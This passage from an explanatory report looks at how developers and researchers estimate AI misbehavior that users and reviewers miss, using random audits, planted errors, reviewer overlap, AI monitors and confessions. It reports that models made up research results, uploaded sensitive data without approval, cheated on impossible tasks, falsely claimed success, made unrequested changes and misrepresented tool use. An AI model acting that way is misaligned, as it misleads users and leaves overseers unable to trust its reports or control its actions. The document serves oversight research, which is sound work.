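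OpenAI's results went the other way. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, the company took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one respond instead. Transformer reports that the new model acted in ways a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25 percent of programming tasks from OpenAI employees, a much higher rate than for GPT-5.5. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. That is rare for a single user, but it amounts to about 2,500 cases per million tasks. The figure probably leaves out misbehavior too subtle for OpenAI's review to recognize.

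In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more cases of concerning model behavior in testing. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company doesn't believe the industry has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI sells these models, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate their problems, though warning about them can make it look responsible.

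Greenblatt doubts that favorable system cards are good evidence of how models behave on work like his. He suspects that companies improve their models partly by targeting the measures they report, so those measures may improve more than the behavior does. He also points out that, according to its system card, Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, about the same rate as earlier models. Impossible tasks are useful for detecting cheating because the tester knows that any claim of success is false, however convincing the report is.

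He is also concerned that people give better models harder tasks. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 1 percent of short tasks and 10 percent of long ones, and a new model halves both rates. If users raise the share of long tasks from 10 to 50 percent, the overall rate of misbehavior rises from 1.9 to 2.75 percent. The developer can then truthfully report that the new model misbehaves half as often on the same tasks, even though its users encounter misbehavior more often.

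Commercial pressure should help, because customers who keep receiving half-finished programs can switch to another company. Greenblatt expects this pressure to fairly quickly fix the problems that are easier to notice and measure. He is more skeptical that it will fix the others, though he isn't sure. A developer that trains only on customers' complaints may remove only the failures that customers notice.

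Whether models behave worse where checking is hard depends largely on whether good behavior carries over from tasks that developers can check to tasks that they can't. A model that learns to report unfinished work accurately in programming may also do so in research, even if nobody can grade the research well. Bad habits could also spread from poorly graded tasks to easily checked ones, and models might then misbehave about equally in both. Misbehavior will be concentrated where checking is hard only if models' habits stay tied to the kind of task where they learned them, or if models respond to signs of whether anyone will check.

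Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. Graders with full logs and plenty of time would score one copy, and graders who saw only the final reports would score the other. Experts would then examine both copies' work on new tasks, some easy to check and some hard.

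## How hidden misbehavior can be estimated

To estimate how much misbehavior users miss, researchers have to examine cases chosen regardless of whether anything looked wrong. The most direct way is to have experts check a random sample of conversations.

### Expert checks of random samples

Suppose a company has stored 100,000 conversations, and users complained about 1,000 of them. Experts check 100 random conversations with a complaint and 100 without one, taking the time to determine whether the AI misbehaved in each.

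| | Complaint | No complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Checked by experts | 100 | 100 |
| Failures found | 60 | 5 |
| Failures implied in the whole group | 600 | 4,950 |

About 5,550 conversations failed, and 11 percent of them drew complaints. Failures are much rarer among conversations without complaints, but there are 99 times as many of those conversations. Begg and Greenes's correction for medical tests works the same way, with positive test results in place of complaints. The method is more reliable here because the experts chose which conversations to review at random rather than by suspicion.

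The result is still rough, because finding 5 failures in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6 to 11 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The silent group could contain anywhere from 1,600 to 11,000 failures, and complaints could cover anywhere from 27 percent of all failures down to 5 percent. If the experts spent 500 hours checking 1,000 silent conversations, at half an hour each, and found 50 failures, the range would narrow to between 3.7 and 6.5 percent. Even a sample of that size would miss misbehavior that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 about 90 percent of the time.

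*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies this kind of sampling to agents that handle simulated customer requests. People judged 120 of 2,160 episodes, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole set. When an AI judge disagreed with these human labels, it had mostly passed work that people marked as failed. But the annotators found it hard to decide whether an agent had followed the company's policy, which is closer to the question of misbehavior than whether the task succeeded.

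Mistakes by the experts matter most where failures are rare. If they wrongly fault 3 in 100 sound answers, about 3 of the 5 failures they report in the silent group are sound answers, and the estimate falls from 4,950 to about 2,000. Experts also need the right material, which for agents includes the logs, because the audit of AI scientist systems did barely better than chance from finished papers alone.

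### Planted errors

Experts overlook some failures too, and seeded errors can measure how many. Researchers plant known errors in the material and count how many of them the reviewers catch. The number of real errors is then roughly

*real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors caught*

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and also find 12 real ones, there are probably about 20 real ones, of which they missed about 8.

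Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

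The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak created by deleting information. From one paper he removed the details of its pre-registration (a research plan filed in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no system raised this possibility. Misbehavior by AI models is also often an omission. For example, an agent that skips 15 of 40 companies without saying so may still write only true sentences.

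A single catch rate can be badly misleading because some kinds of error are much harder to catch than others. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of planted wrong numbers and 10 percent of planted omissions, with equally many of each planted, and find 8 real errors of each kind. Dividing the 16 real errors they found by their overall catch rate of 45 percent gives an estimate of about 36. Estimating each kind separately gives 10 wrong numbers and 80 omissions, or 90 errors. Litvak suggests this kind of correction but notes that it doesn't work for errors no system can catch, because there are no detected errors to scale up.

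The method also assumes that real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones. The models caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he had to make the errors subtler. He doesn't know how closely the final set resembles the errors in real papers. He also didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments unrelated to planted errors were right.

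Testers can also set up a situation instead of planting an error, such as by assigning a task that is impossible to complete honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of attempts. Such tests can measure how a model behaves when it can't succeed, but not how often users give it such tasks.

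### Overlap between reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Suppose one finds 60 errors in a set of reports, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two thirds. If she caught two thirds of all errors, her 50 finds imply a total of 75:

*60 × 50 / 40 = 75*

Together they found 70 different errors, so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

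The estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of errors. If the reports contain another 25 errors that neither reviewer can recognize, the estimate is still 75, although the true number is 100. False alarms make the estimate too high. If each reviewer's list includes 10 false alarms that the other's doesn't, the correct calculation is 50 × 40 / 40, which gives only 50 errors.

AI reviewers seem to share many blind spots. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of people and two AI models on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The correlation between mistakes was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people and a model, where 0 means the mistakes were unrelated and 1 means they were on exactly the same questions.

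In an invented example, two reviewers each catch 650 of 1,000 errors. If the errors they miss are unrelated, the number they both catch gives the right total. If their misses are as strongly correlated as the two models' mistakes, the estimate is about 760. With the correlation between a person's and a model's mistakes, it is about 820. Pairing a person with a model therefore gives a better estimate than pairing two models, but it is still too low.

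### When AI helps the reviewers

AI assistance could make expert audits cheaper, but it can lead reviewers to repeat the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues also tested this, in a study led by Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, with coauthors from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the group's answer.

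Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with short justifications. A third group worked through subtasks that Gemini had prepared, and on at least one dataset most of these were already filled in. The table shows how accuracy changed with each kind of help.

| Questions | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
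| All | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Those the model alone got wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Those the model alone got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They also became worse at recognizing unsafe plans for agents. On one set of detailed plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with candidate answers and to 84.9 percent with subtasks. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time.

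This could seriously distort an audit. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and raters would catch 37 of them unaided but only 21 when given candidate answers. An auditor who scaled up those 21 using the unaided catch rate would estimate about 57 wrong answers. The catch rate has to come from the same reviewers, working with the same tools, as the audit itself.

The records don't show that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On two of the eight datasets, the assisting models also lacked the web search that the comparison models had. These weaknesses make the size of the drop uncertain, though the drop was similar for both kinds of help.

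Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw evidence but not the model's verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them advice. Auditors could easily adopt both practices.

An error in the researchers' own data collection is instructive for audits. On one dataset, the software silently discarded 25.8 percent of the unaided ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from the group with subtasks, whose interface constrained what they could type. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks on that dataset before the researchers found and fixed the problem.

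### AI systems that read logs at scale

Experts can check hundreds of conversations, but a large developer may have billions, so developers use AI models for most of the reading. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents at Meta. They studied hundreds of sessions that programmers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. AI classifiers then searched for these problems in nearly 43,000 randomly chosen sessions and flagged 29.2 percent.

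Many of these were failures with no sign of misbehavior, such as getting stuck in a loop or calling a tool incorrectly. In 6.6 percent of sessions, the agent made changes nobody had requested. Because the sessions were a random sample, the count includes problems that no programmer marked. But the categories came from sessions that programmers disliked, so the method finds unnoticed cases of familiar problems and may miss kinds of misbehavior that users never notice.

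The share of conversations an AI reader flags isn't the share with misbehavior, because the reader misses some cases and flags some innocent ones. If both rates are known, the true share is

*(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

Suppose a reader flags 5 percent of conversations, catches 70 percent of misbehavior and wrongly flags 3 percent of good conversations. The true share of misbehavior is then (5 − 3) / (70 − 3), or about 3 percent. If the reader actually wrongly flags 4 percent of good conversations, the true share is only about 1.5 percent, so an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate can change the estimate by a factor of two. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tested 22 models as monitors, found that most of them could reduce missed cases only by accepting more false alarms.

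An AI reviewer may also catch much less of the kinds of misbehavior it isn't looking for. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, found that AI reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. *Hodoscope* (2026) proposes a method that needs no list of known problems. It compares groups of agents and highlights actions that are unusually common in one group for a person to examine. The method wouldn't highlight a habit that every group shares.

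Developers have published several results from real use. In 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.8 percent of answers from the thinking version of GPT-5 on ChatGPT traffic contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0 percent for its earlier model o3. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had flagged one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single outputs of the model). An agent may need hundreds of completions for one task, and if it needs 300, a rate just below that limit could affect up to 3 percent of tasks. Anthropic also found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Users would have great difficulty noticing these cases.

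OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the most thorough check of such estimates among these examples. As in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI has a new model respond to real conversations users had with an earlier model, and automatic graders count unwanted behavior. After release, OpenAI measures the same behavior in real traffic and compares the results with its predictions. It analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some were much further off.

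The method can reveal misbehavior that users would hardly notice. For example, GPT-5.1 used a web browsing tool as a calculator but presented this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A user could get a correct sum but wrongly believe the model had looked something up. OpenAI says the simulation would have exposed the problem before release.

The prediction and the later measurement can agree even if the graders miss many cases. If they miss half the cases both times, both numbers will be half the true rate. OpenAI also says the method can't reliably measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still mean 5,000 cases in a billion messages.

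Outside researchers can get useful estimates without access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations with newer OpenAI models. On average, the resulting rates were within roughly a factor of three of OpenAI's own estimates. For six types of agent-related misbehavior, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat's short chats contain few situations where an agent could misreport a long task.

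Sample size also limits what outsiders can find. A behavior has to occur in an average of about 3 out of 100,000 conversations for outsiders to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it in a sample of that size. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's internal reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in estimates of misbehavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but estimates of how often a model concealed its uncertainty became about three times less accurate.

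Experts can check how well an AI reader works by examining random samples of both the conversations it flagged and those it passed. The calculation is the same as in the complaints example, with the AI's flags in place of complaints. Developers who check only the flagged conversations can learn how many flags are false, but not how much misbehavior the reader missed.

### Asking models to report their own failures

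A model may have information about its work that no reviewer has. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a "confession", after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

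In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. A user who trusted the labels would have thought the model had followed the instruction. In the confession, the model reported that it had not followed it.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If so, the model left about 9 percent of its violations unconfessed if it broke its instructions in half of the responses, and 44 percent if it did so in a tenth. Estimating hidden misbehavior requires the share of violations left unconfessed, because that determines how far to scale up the number of confessed violations.

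OpenAI says the missed cases occurred mostly when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore much less useful for finding honest errors than shortcuts the model can recognize, which could help separate misbehavior from error. If a model gives a false word count in its answer and admits it in the confession, a simple counting mistake becomes a less likely explanation, though the model may have checked the count only when asked to confess.

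A developer could request confessions after a random sample of real tasks and have experts check some of the reports in which the model admits nothing. The 4.4 percent figure shouldn't replace those checks, because it comes from artificial tests of a small proof of concept. In one experiment, confessions became more accurate even as training with a weak grader taught the model to cheat in its answers. OpenAI hasn't shown that this would happen in large-scale training.

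### Following users over time

Checks of conversations and logs can't count harm that hasn't happened yet. To estimate it, researchers would have to choose users at random when they receive advice and contact them again at fixed times, whether or not they complain. The researchers would also need a comparison group, as in the trials of personal advice.

Researchers miss any harm that appears after the follow-up ends. If harm takes two years to appear on average and surfaces at a constant rate, they will observe 39 percent of it in a one-year study, 63 percent in a two-year study and 92 percent in a five-year study. By then, people will have long since stopped using the model that gave the advice.

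People who drop out can cause an even larger problem. Suppose 1,000 people receive advice, 700 answer a survey a year later, and 35 of those 700 (5 percent) report a certain harm. If 15 percent of the other 300 were also harmed, perhaps because harmed users were more likely to abandon the service and ignore its emails, the true share is 8 percent. Without any assumption about the 300, the true share could be from 3.5 to 33.5 percent.

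For some questions, researchers can save a random sample of answers that nobody can grade yet and grade them later, for instance after an election or once a company publishes its accounts. They don't need to contact anyone to do this. The method measures whether the answers were right, but not what users did with them.

### Questions that experts get wrong

All these methods depend on someone eventually being able to recognize a wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe tasks where this is doubtful, which they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for a good result, and human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photo is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably recognize buses. Deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a more advanced model is much harder to supervise.

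Experts can go wrong when they combine evidence. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three make it look safe is 0.1 percent. If they all depend on the same false assumption, that chance can be as high as 10 percent. An expert who overlooks this connection will be far too confident, even if she finds no mistake in any single test. A second expert with the same training may agree with her, and an audit would record no error.

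Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI models may also make mistakes that people wouldn't make or think to look for. If so, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors planted by people than of the errors that remain in a model's work, and estimates based on planted errors will be too low.

This argument mainly concerns future AI systems doing research on AI safety, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. In most fields, later results also expose mistakes that experts once shared. Physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But that took decades, and an estimate made in the meantime would have counted the mistaken answers as correct.

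### The comparison with medicine

Hospitals rely partly on staff to report when care harms a patient. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared these reports with a review of patient charts, in which trained readers looked for clues such as an order for an antidote and then examined the case. The chart review found at least ten times as many harmful events as the staff reports. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed studies of drug side effects and found that in the median study, 94 percent went unreported, or about one report for every 17 cases.

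Multiplying the number of recorded AI incidents by ten or 17 would not give a reliable total, because even in medicine the ratio of actual to reported cases varies widely. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, between 82 and 98 percent of side effects went unreported, so the actual number was about 5.6 to 50 times the reported number.

The factor depends on how likely people are to notice a problem and report it, which differs between hospitals and chatbots. Nurses and doctors observe their patients, know what complications to expect and usually have a reporting system at work. Someone who asks a chatbot about her taxes has no comparable advantages. Medical charts also contain test results and later symptoms, while a saved conversation usually ends before the user has acted on the answer. An audit of conversations might therefore miss harm that a chart review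 would find.

A single factor also can't correct a comparison between subjects. In the invented example about coding and tax, multiplying both counts by ten would leave misbehavior looking far more common in coding, although it was twice as common in tax.
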